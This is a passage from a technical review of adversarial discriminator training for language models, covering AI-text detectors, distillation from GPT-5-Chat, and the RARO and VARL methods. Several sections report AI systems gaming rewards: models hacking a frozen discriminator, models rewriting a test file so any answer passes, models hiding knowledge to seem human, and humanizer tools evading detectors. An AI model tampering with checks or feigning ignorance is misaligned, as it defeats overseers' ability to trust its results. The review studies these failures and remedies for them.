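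A detector also trains on many machine texts, so it picks up the generator's habits, which Hashimoto and colleagues found human judges don't know well enough. But probabilities alone aren't enough to identify machine text. DetectGPT, an older detector that checks how small rewordings change a text's probability, scored 46%, no better than guessing.

Hager and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the conversations. One that used only word frequencies scored 47%, while a small language model scored 78%, matching Claude Opus 4.6. The useful clues were therefore in how words were combined, and a small model could learn them from a few hundred examples.

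Training explains part of classifiers' advantage over people. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, untrained people correctly identified only 47% of AI conversation replies, and simple trained classifiers beat them on most tasks. In another version, people received feedback, and the researchers gave a classifier only as many examples as those people saw. People were then better than the classifier at telling human color estimates from AI ones. The classifier still did better on two other visual tasks, which used lists of objects in a picture and records of where someone had looked.

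Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar machines. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the AI was ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. ELIZA follows handwritten rules, so its word choices don't follow a language model's probabilities. Claude and GPT-5.5 could recognize its behavior as mechanical, which suggests that detectors and language models would work better together, though Hager and colleagues didn't test this.

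For longer and more formal writing, the most careful comparison is by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They tested four detectors on 1,992 passages of news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. Four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, had written the machine versions. They counted two kinds of error:

- **False positives**, where the detector calls human writing AI-generated.
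- **False negatives**, where it accepts AI-generated writing as human.

A detector scores each text, and its user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, fewer human writers are falsely accused, but the detector misses more machine text.

Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human text for machine text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. It also largely kept its accuracy on passages of under 50 words and on text altered by StealthGPT, a "humanizer" tool that rewrites machine text to avoid detection. Two other commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, did well on longer passages but were unreliable on very short ones and vulnerable to the humanizer. The open-source detector, based on RoBERTa, was the weakest. Only Pangram could detect AI writing accurately while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human texts.

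Jabarian and Imas also report the chance that a detector gives a random machine passage a higher AI score than a random human one. This is the detector's accuracy in a forced choice, so subtracting it from 1 gives the fooling rate. Pangram's accuracy was 1 or very close to it, so the four models almost never fooled it. By contrast, GPT-4.5 fooled people 73% of the time, but unlike these models it was playing a character, and its judges saw only a few chat messages, which give less evidence than a formal passage.

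These detectors faced models that hadn't trained against them, and a fixed detector loses its value once a model does.

### Whether people want human-like text

Passing as human can conflict with being useful. GPT-4o was a popular assistant, yet with the plain prompt it passed as human no more often than ELIZA. In Jones and Bergen's games, lacking knowledge that an AI would have was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was a real person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the successful models won by making human-like mistakes. A model rewarded for winning could learn to hide its knowledge, like the machine Turing described that gets sums wrong on purpose.

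A model's ability to pass as human also seems largely separate from its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a model passed as human and its scores on conventional performance measures.

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured human-like tone with HumT, which uses a language model to estimate how much more a text sounds like the words of a person than of a thing. In datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers, they found that users preferred the less human-like answer in many contexts. Human-like answers tended to sound warmer and socially closer, which the researchers link to risks such as deception and overreliance on the model. Their second method, DumT, trains a model to sound less human-like while keeping its performance.

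This is good evidence against giving every assistant a chatty human persona. It is weaker evidence against training on a discriminator in general, because people also write encyclopedia articles and instruction manuals, which don't need a human-like tone in this sense. A model could learn to write those as people do without adopting a human persona.

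## 2025–2026: discriminators trained alongside large language models

Unlike a fixed detector, a co-trained discriminator can adapt as the generator learns to exploit it. But by 2021 the method had a poor reputation for text because it was unstable and rarely beat ordinary language modelling. Researchers returned to it in late 2025 with much stronger generators and discriminators. TextGAIL's discriminator had 125 million parameters, while most of the new ones have billions and encode a great deal about language and facts before adversarial training starts. Work on mathematical reasoning had also produced dependable software for GRPO, in which a discriminator can serve as a reward model that keeps learning.

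Researchers also had a new need for the method. Reinforcement learning had greatly improved models on problems with a verifier, but many tasks have plenty of good examples and no verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) mentions analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis. A discriminator needs only the examples. These often come from a stronger model, so a generator that fools the discriminator may be passing as that model rather than as a person. Other researchers keep the verifier and add a discriminator, as in *Right in the Right Way* (2026).

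### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to their best models usually provide only the text, not the probabilities, so the standard method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This method never trains the student on its own writing, which leaves it open to exposure bias.

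Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, replaced most of the fine-tuning with adversarial training. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), works like this:

1. Collect GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Make the discriminator from a copy of the student, with an added output that gives one score to a whole answer.
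3. Warm up both models for one pass over the data. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
4. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable.
5. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and train the discriminator on the pairs. Then go back to step 4, for two more passes over the data.

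The discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's answer always counted as the preferred one.

GPT-4o then compared the trained students' answers with its own reference answers. A score of 50 means it rated the two equally. The table gives the results on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 and wrote 329 tokens on average.

| Student | Score before training | Score after fine-tuning | Score after GAD | Tokens after fine-tuning | Tokens after GAD |
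|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat fine-tuning for every student, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also helped on three sets of prompts from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made the students worse. For example, the 14-billion-parameter student started at 49.1 on one of these sets, Dolly, and scored 48.2 after fine-tuning and 50.4 after GAD. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

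The fine-tuned student scored lower than the GAD student but shared more short phrases with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning copies the teacher's wording, while GAD learns the teacher's broader style.

They also removed or changed parts of the method:

- **Warm-up.** Without the student's warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. Without the discriminator's, it fell to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning.
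- **Loss.** Binary cross-entropy, the loss in Goodfellow and colleagues' original method, lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.9.
- **Size.** Giving that student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score to 47.8. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two models should be evenly matched.

### Freezing the discriminator

Chi and colleagues' most important experiment tests whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator for two passes to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores.

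With a frozen discriminator, the student was hacking the reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. The simple example of brief and long replies predicts this collapse. With a co-trained discriminator, the student did not collapse at any point in the run, which lasted roughly 1,600 adversarial steps.

For each model, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, but they didn't say what lengths they accepted. They therefore screened the models in the table for excessive length, the main symptom of hacking in this experiment. If any versions of the GAD students failed that screen, co-training was less stable than the headline result suggests. The screen can't have produced the contrast between the two discriminators, because that contrast appears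 during training, before anyone selects a version.

The answer lengths in the table also call for caution. Fine-tuned students wrote about as much as GPT-5-Chat, while the GAD students wrote up to a third more. Chi and colleagues say GAD preserves the student's original length, but on these prompts the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439. An optimal discriminator would have penalized that growth, since overlong answers were more typical of the student than of the teacher. Language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so some of GAD's gain in GPT-4o's scores may come from length. The experiment is good evidence that co-training prevents a runaway collapse, but it doesn't show that co-training removes smaller drifts.

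### When every answer gets the same score

Other researchers who reran GAD got smaller gains. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same teacher, with students of 1 to 3 billion parameters and one adversarial pass instead of two. GAD beat fine-tuning by 1.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student and by about half a point for two others. For the smallest student, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it did half a point worse than fine-tuning.

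Cui and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a mismatch between the discriminator's loss and GRPO. The loss compares each of the student's answers only with the teacher's, whereas GRPO learns only from differences among the student's own answers.

The loss even favors giving all the student's answers the same score. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student has written two answers. If both score 0, the average loss is 0.127. If one scores 1 and the other −1, their average score is still 0, but the loss rises to 0.181. A discriminator can therefore get very good at recognizing the teacher while its scores give little indication of which student answer is better. GRPO then worsens the problem by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.00 and 1.01 become −1 and +1, so a meaningless difference has as much effect as a large one.

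In a full GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had scores whose spread was less than 15% of the overall spread. Cui and colleagues added a penalty that pulls each group's scores toward the spacing of a bell curve, then exaggerated the larger differences before GRPO used the scores. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2, and the share of its answers that beat the reference rose from 25% to 45%. The change added almost nothing to training time. However, the penalty pushes the discriminator to spread out its scores even when the answers are equally good.

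### RARO: a critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues wanted to teach a model to reason when each training example has only a question and an expert's final answer. Maximum likelihood training is impractical because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. With a discriminator, the model can use any chain of reasoning, as long as its final answer resembles the expert's.

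Their method is called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO). One language model plays both the generator, which they call the policy, and the discriminator, which they call the critic. The critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then names the better answer or declares a tie. On the math tasks, the rewards are:

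| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

Allowing the critic to declare a tie keeps the policy from drifting once it has become as good as the expert. If the critic had to choose, it could only guess, so each of the policy's answers would receive a reward of 0 or 1 at random. GRPO would then reinforce some answers and discourage others by chance, moving the model away from the expert's level. With a tie available, every answer receives 0.6, so GRPO has no differences to reinforce and the model stays where it is. The critic's own reward encourages it to declare a tie when it is unsure. A guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, so a tie earns more whenever the critic is less than 55% sure.

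Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers, so that the critic can still recognize old tricks. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic kept forgetting. The critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and it eventually labeled every pair a tie. Christiano had warned of such cycles years earlier and recommended a replay buffer to prevent them.

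Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, including Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.4% of these puzzles after RARO, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning and 57.7% after training with a verifier. It learned to try combinations, reject wrong ones and go back, although the expert answers contained no such search. When it could reason for twice as long as in training, it solved 61.3%.

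DeepMath is a set of varied math problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. For the third task, the model wrote poems from short prompts, and about 40,000 published poems from the Poetry Foundation served as the expert answers. GPT-5 compared each generated poem with the published one.

| Model size | DeepMath, fine-tuning | DeepMath, RARO | DeepMath, verifier | Poems preferred to the real one, fine-tuning | Poems preferred to the real one, RARO |
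|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% |

RARO's advantage over fine-tuning grew with model size. On DeepMath it also beat every other verifier-free method Cai and colleagues tried, though it scored 7 to 10 points below training with a verifier. The math results are strong evidence that a critic can teach more than style, because the answers are graded on whether they are correct, however well they are written.

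The poetry results are harder to interpret because GPT-5 judged which poem was better, not which one a person wrote, so 25% isn't a fooling rate. Training was also less stable on poetry, where the policy's and critic's rewards fluctuated. For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for a tie at 0.5, so declaring a tie earns no more on average than guessing at random, but they didn't test whether this caused the fluctuations.

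On DeepMath, removing any one component from the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy:

| Version | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason in writing | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. A critic without reasoning labeled every pair a tie, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. The full method's critic still eventually labeled about 70% of pairs as ties. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solves well under half of DeepMath's problems, which suggests that its critic rated many wrong answers as equal to the expert's. This may be one reason a verifier still works better.

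### Keeping the student's old answers

RARO's replay buffer raises the question of which answers a discriminator should learn from. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show that the choice changes the reward itself. With GAD's loss, the optimal score for an answer is

log( teacher's probability / probability in the discriminator's student examples ) + a constant for each prompt

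This is the logit of the optimal discriminator, except that the denominator is the answer's probability among the student answers used to train the discriminator. GAD trains the discriminator only on the student's latest answers, so the reward changes after every update. Once the student stops making an error, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of it, even if the student could easily start making it again.

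Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. If the discriminator trains only on current answers, the gap between the reward for A and the reward for B is

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Now suppose that recent versions of the student gave A and B equally often, and that half of the discriminator's examples come from them. The mixture contains 35% A and 65% B, so the gap becomes

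log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = log 7.43 ≈ 2.01

A still earns more, but the reward reacts less to a temporary change in the student. In this small example, GRPO would behave the same with or without the old examples, because it rescales the rewards in each group and only two values occur. With three or more kinds of answer, old examples can change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, and so affect training.

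Old examples also bias the reward. Suppose the student matches the teacher, with 80% A, while the old answers are still evenly split. The mixture is then 65% A, and the reward for A is about 0.77 higher than for B, so training pushes the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that old examples make the reward more accurate overall if they reduce its random error by more than the bias they add. The proof assumes that this condition holds. The pool of old comparisons covers only about 16 training steps, which should keep the bias low.

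They replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from this pool. The student still learned only from its fresh answers, and the discriminator saw the same number of examples as in GAD. They trained a Qwen and a Llama student, each with three random seeds, and had three language models judge the answers on four sets of prompts. The average gain over GAD ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points. All 24 comparisons favored the new method, though they aren't independent because they share students and prompts.

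Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator recognized the teacher's answer when it was paired with a fresh one from the student. In one pair of runs, its accuracy fell below 50% six times under GAD and once with the pool, so training was somewhat smoother with the pool. Average accuracy was about 90% under both methods. The judges' higher scores show that the answers improved, but the students still fooled their own discriminator only about one time in ten, far from the 50% that would make them indistinguishable from GPT-5-Chat.

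GAD's lead over fine-tuning depended on the student and the judge. For the Qwen student, the lead averaged 0.1, 0.5 and 1.9 points under the three judges. For the Llama student, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 points.

### SODA: a cheaper alternative

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that distillation doesn't need adversarial training. They object that GAD has to keep a second large network in memory, generate several answers to every prompt at every step, and keep the two networks in balance.

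The method is based on the observation that a small model's answers are nearly always worse than GPT-5-Chat's. Before any training, the small model (the student) generates one answer to each prompt. It then fine-tunes on answers from GPT-5-Chat (the teacher) as a warm-up. Finally, it trains with DPO, using the teacher's answer as the preferred one and its own original answer as the rejected one throughout. This resembles a single round of SPIN, except that the rejected answers come from before the warm-up.

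The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons across four student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four prompt sets. The average gain was 0.9 points. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory.

SODA is best regarded as about as good as GAD while needing far fewer computing resources. Its advantage in quality is doubtful because Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from Chi and colleagues instead of running GAD themselves. Chen and colleagues' student models always took the most probable next token, while Chi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and this difference could easily change a score by a point.

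The rejected answers have to come from the student. Using another model's answers lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. The score also fell, to 47.8, when Chen and colleagues replaced the rejected answers with fresh ones from the student after 200 steps of training. They explain that the student had improved by then, so its answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's.

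SODA still has the problem of a fixed target, even though its results seem to contradict those of GAD, where a discriminator that stopped learning led to hacking, and SPIN, where a second round with new answers helped. In the earlier example of brief and long replies, the teacher replies briefly 60% of the time and the original student 20% of the time. If the warm-up alone brings the student to 60%, DPO still favors brevity, because the rejected answers are mostly long. With SODA's setting of β = 0.1, the exact solution would multiply the odds of a brief reply by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. SODA avoids this in practice by training for only one pass, so it relies on stopping early, while a co-trained discriminator would stop favoring brevity once the student had caught up.

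Chen and colleagues acknowledge another limit. As a student approaches the teacher's ability, some of its original answers will be as good as the teacher's, and training will push it away from those answers. They expect this to matter for models of around 72 billion parameters and above.

### Larger discriminators and human targets

GAD worked best when the discriminator was the same size as the student. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Like RARO, their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), uses only final answers, but it has a separate discriminator that reads one answer at a time. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer rather than a generated one.

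They first tested RAL on problems that have a verifier, which they used only to measure the results. The table shows the average score the verifier gave on test problems, as a percentage.

| Task | Training with the verifier | Fine-tuning | RAL, smaller discriminator | RAL, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8 | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9 (4 billion) |
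| Number puzzles in code | 85.8 | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7 billion) | 87.8 (32 billion) |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 67.9 | 94.5 | 77.3 (8 billion) | 81.6 (32 billion) |

With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched or beat training with the verifier. This may be partly because a verifier gives every wrong answer the same score, while the discriminator tended to score near misses higher than other wrong answers. The comparison isn't quite even, because Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. On the chemistry task, ordinary fine-tuning beat all the other methods.

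Bou and colleagues suggest that a discriminator may at first rely on superficial differences such as length or formatting, but once the generator has matched those, it has to rely on deeper ones. How deep these are depends on the discriminator's ability, which may explain why a larger one helped. Bou and colleagues also skip the discriminator's updates when its accuracy gets too high, much as Lamb and colleagues did in 2016, so that a large discriminator doesn't become too strong for the generator. GAD has no such rule.

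They also ran their own comparison of a frozen judge and a co-trained discriminator. The generator had to write abstracts of research papers. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but this information wasn't in its prompt. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each generated abstract beside a real one and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, which a classifier didn't label as clearly biomedical. With the co-trained discriminator, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they stayed about as varied as at the start.

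This is mode collapse, but the comparison isolates the effect of freezing the judge less well than GAD's experiment does. The frozen judge was also a different model from the trained one, worked from a prompt, and had never trained on the reference abstracts.

The last experiment used human writing as the target. A 32-billion-parameter generator wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. The discriminator had 235 billion parameters and also trained on the generator's past abstracts. People who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one, as did five language models.

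| Source of the generated abstracts | Fooling rate, people | Fooling rate, language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The 55% figure has a margin of error of nine points, so these experts couldn't tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The generator had fooled them 44% of the time before training, so the improvement for human readers was modest. It was much larger for the language models, from at most 4% to 35%, but they could still usually spot the generated abstract. During training, the fooling rate sometimes dropped sharply before recovering.

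Bou and colleagues report that the abstracts became more coherent during training, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings and experiments designed to test them. But the generator was given only a title, so it had invented those findings. Real grant abstracts often describe preliminary results, and a discriminator that sees only the title and abstract can reward a plausible result but cannot check whether it is true. Bou and colleagues propose that future work give both models the real results.

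## 2026: adding a discriminator to a test of correctness

A discriminator can reward a plausible research finding without knowing whether it is true. A verifier has the opposite weakness. Unit tests can confirm that a program works, but they give a complete rewrite the same reward as a small repair. They also reward a model that passes by tampering with the tests. In *Right in the Right Way*, which appeared in July 2026, Damani and colleagues use both. Their method, Verifier-Gated Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), gives an answer y to a prompt x the reward

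V(y) × D(φ(y), x)

Here V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the example answers, which are usually human. The function φ selects the input to the discriminator, such as the final code without the reasoning. The generator learns through GRPO, with eight answers to each prompt.

### Multiplying or adding

Earlier systems added a discriminator's reward to the reward for correctness. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When they rewarded it only for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords, and a KL penalty didn't stop this. Adding a reward from a discriminator trained alongside the model brought back variety.

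Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to mathematics in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*. Their discriminator scores short stretches of reasoning, and the average score is added to the reward for a correct final answer. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 54.0% to 61.3%. Adding the score has an advantage over VARL when every answer is wrong, because the discriminator can still rank the answers. VARL would give them all a reward of 0, and the generator would learn nothing from them.

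Adding the two scores is a problem because a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose a model can either try to solve a puzzle or alter the test so that any answer passes. The discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5, whether right or wrong, and tampered answers 0.02.

| Answer | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
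| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tampered | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

An honest, correct answer earns the most under both the sum and the product, but a model can't choose to be correct. If its honest attempts succeed with probability s, they earn s + 0.5 on average under the sum, which is more than tampering earns only when s is above 52%. Under the product they earn 0.5s on average, which is more than tampering earns once s is above 4%. Training on the sum can therefore teach a model to cheat while it is still learning the task.

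The product can still be higher for tampered answers when no honest attempt in a group succeeds. With four tampered answers and four wrong ones, the rewards are 0.02 and 0. Standard GRPO would divide by the standard deviation, turning these into +1 and −1, as if the tampered answers were real successes. Damani and colleagues leave out that division, so the values are +0.01 and −0.01.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, describe a related problem that arises when every answer in a group is correct. Only the secondary reward can then rank the answers, and rescaling magnifies tiny differences. In their example, seven of eight correct answers tie on the secondary reward and the eighth scores 0.01 lower. A version of GRPO that rescales each reward separately gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.47, while a wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1.87.

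Damani and colleagues found that the choice between sum and product made little difference in bug fixing, where the two rewards mostly agreed, but a great deal in a puzzle task where the model could alter a test file. Other researchers have also had trouble with sums. When Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) added a reward for brevity in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the model's responses became shorter and less accurate at every weight they tested. Multiplying the rewards avoided this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent improved once wrong answers no longer received bonuses for things like low cost.

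In those two cases the secondary reward was easier to exploit, whereas tampering exploits the main reward. Multiplying the two rewards helps with both problems because a high score on one adds little when the other is low.

### Training the discriminator only on answers that pass

A wrong answer gets no reward whatever its discriminator score, so that score matters only for answers that pass the correctness test. Damani and colleagues therefore train the discriminator on the example answers and only those generated answers that pass. If it were also trained on failed answers, it could identify much of the generated text by its mistakes, which the verifier already catches, and might learn little about how the model's correct answers differ from a person's.

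They also take several precautions against the instability seen in earlier adversarial training. The discriminator starts from the same language model as the generator and trains for 20 steps before the generator starts learning. Half of its generated examples are recent, and half are a random sample of all earlier passing answers. Like Bou and colleagues' discriminator, it skips updates when its accuracy gets too high, here 80% or more on the latest answers.

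### How the reward determines the divergence

VARL uses the discriminator's probability directly, but it could first apply some other function g to it. Let p(z) be the share of example answers with features z, and q(z) the share of the generator's passing answers with those features. With an optimal discriminator, the average reward for a prompt is

pass rate × sum over z of q(z) g( p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)) )

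The generator can raise this by passing more often or by making q more like p. The choice of g determines how the formula measures the difference between p and q:

| g(D) | The sum equals | Divergence | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(D/(1 − D)) | −KL(q‖p) | Reverse KL | Any number |
| −log(1 − D) | log 2 − KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q | One side of Jensen–Shannon | 0 upward, no limit |
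| √(D/(1 − D)) | 1 − H² | Squared Hellinger, H² | 0 upward, no limit |
| D | ½ − Δ/4 | Vincze–Le Cam, Δ | 0 to 1 |

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives the result in the first row for imitation learning. It works badly with a verifier, where wrong answers earn 0. The logit is negative for anything the generator produces more often than people do, so a correct answer of that kind would earn less than a wrong one. The second and third functions are never negative, but they have no upper limit, so a single answer with a very high score can dominate an update. Using D itself avoids both problems.

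The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is

Δ = sum over z of (p(z) − q(z))² / (p(z) + q(z))

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. For the wordy model in the earlier example, Δ is 0.33. (Each update treats the discriminator's scores as fixed, so only the logit makes the update follow the slope of its divergence exactly. The other functions still reward whatever the generator produces too rarely.)

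Experiments outside text give this choice mixed support. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better reward functions for game-playing agents. The best one was bounded, as D is, and they think this made training more stable. But when they compared three bounded functions on one arcade game, D did worst. At a logit of −1.8, D gives a reward of 0.14, while the discovered function gives about 0.004. A steeper function might also penalize suspicious text more effectively.

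### Small repairs and ominous stories

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, each with unit tests and a human repair, and kept 500 more for testing. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits small. A model trained on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite the whole program. Supervised fine-tuning on the human repairs produced small edits but low accuracy.

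In one published example, a program sorted a list in a way that left its variable empty and used the wrong symbol for powers. The fine-tuned model corrected only the symbol. The model trained on unit tests replaced the program with one that was also wrong. VARL moved the sorting to its own line, corrected the symbol and left the rest unchanged.

Stories have no correct answer, so a Gemini model that compares two stories replaced the verifier. The examples were 25,000 popular stories that people had written for prompts on Reddit. A different judge, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation on 200 new prompts. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22% with VARL.

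Training on the Gemini judge's reward alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but over half the stories were ominous, compared with 10% of the human ones. About 30% were overwritten, while almost none were under any other method. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate, and its stories tended to fall into repetitive loops. Training on the discriminator alone kept the stories close to human ones but barely improved the win rate.

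VARL therefore achieved nearly all the improvement that the judge's reward produced, without the same collapse in style. As with RARO's poems, the 22% isn't a fooling rate, and GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story 78% of the time. The evidence on style is also limited. Damani and colleagues had a language model label each story's tone, pacing, ending and a dozen other attributes, and the discriminator had trained on descriptions covering many of the same attributes. The results show that VARL can match the attributes it is given, but they are weaker evidence that it can match others.

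### A test the model can rewrite

The third experiment used a task designed for studying reward hacking, from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The task uses the same kind of number puzzle as RARO's Countdown test. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns both. It can solve the puzzle or change the test to accept any answer. Researchers can run the original test afterward to see which it did.

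Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad examples in the fine-tuning data can lead a model to hack. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote their demonstrations, and about 1.2% of those they kept contained unrequested hacks. After fine-tuning on the kept demonstrations and then training on the test's result, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked more than 96% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, six of the eight models they tried never learned to hack.

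Damani and colleagues made the problem harder by using demonstrations that contained hacks 10% of the time. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples and compared ways to continue training it. When the test result was the only reward, hacking stayed above 96%, both without a KL penalty and with the penalty's coefficient β set to 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, hacking fell to 1%, and the model solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the unaltered test.

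The KL penalty was weak because it was small compared with the reward for passing the test. If the fine-tuned model hacks 1% of the time, a model that always hacks, in the same ways, has a KL divergence from it of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while the reward for passing the test is 1. Damani and colleagues add that a hacked answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one, so hacking barely increases a penalty calculated token by token.

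VARL's model started to hack at around step 30, but the rate soon fell back. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to associate them with the generator. This is consistent with the low score an optimal discriminator would give a hack. If nearly all of the generator's passing answers are hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, that score is about 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09.

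But the same arithmetic doesn't explain why hacking fell as low as 1%. At that rate, an optimal discriminator would give hacks 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 and honest answers only 0.48, because hacks would now be more common in the demonstrations than in the generator's output. Training should then push hacking back up toward 10%. Perhaps hacks had become too rare for either network to learn much from them. VARL penalizes a hack only for being unlike the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues say that it won't always prevent hacking and that it depends on demonstrations of good behavior. If most of the demonstrations had contained hacks, the discriminator would have encouraged hacking.

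Simpler remedies also work for this hack. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacked demonstrations before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Penalizing changes to the files, which software can detect by comparing them with the originals, brought hacking below 20%. Both remedies require someone to know what to look for. The discriminator was given no such instructions, so it may be more useful against unanticipated hacks, provided they are visible in its input.

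### Choosing what the discriminator sees

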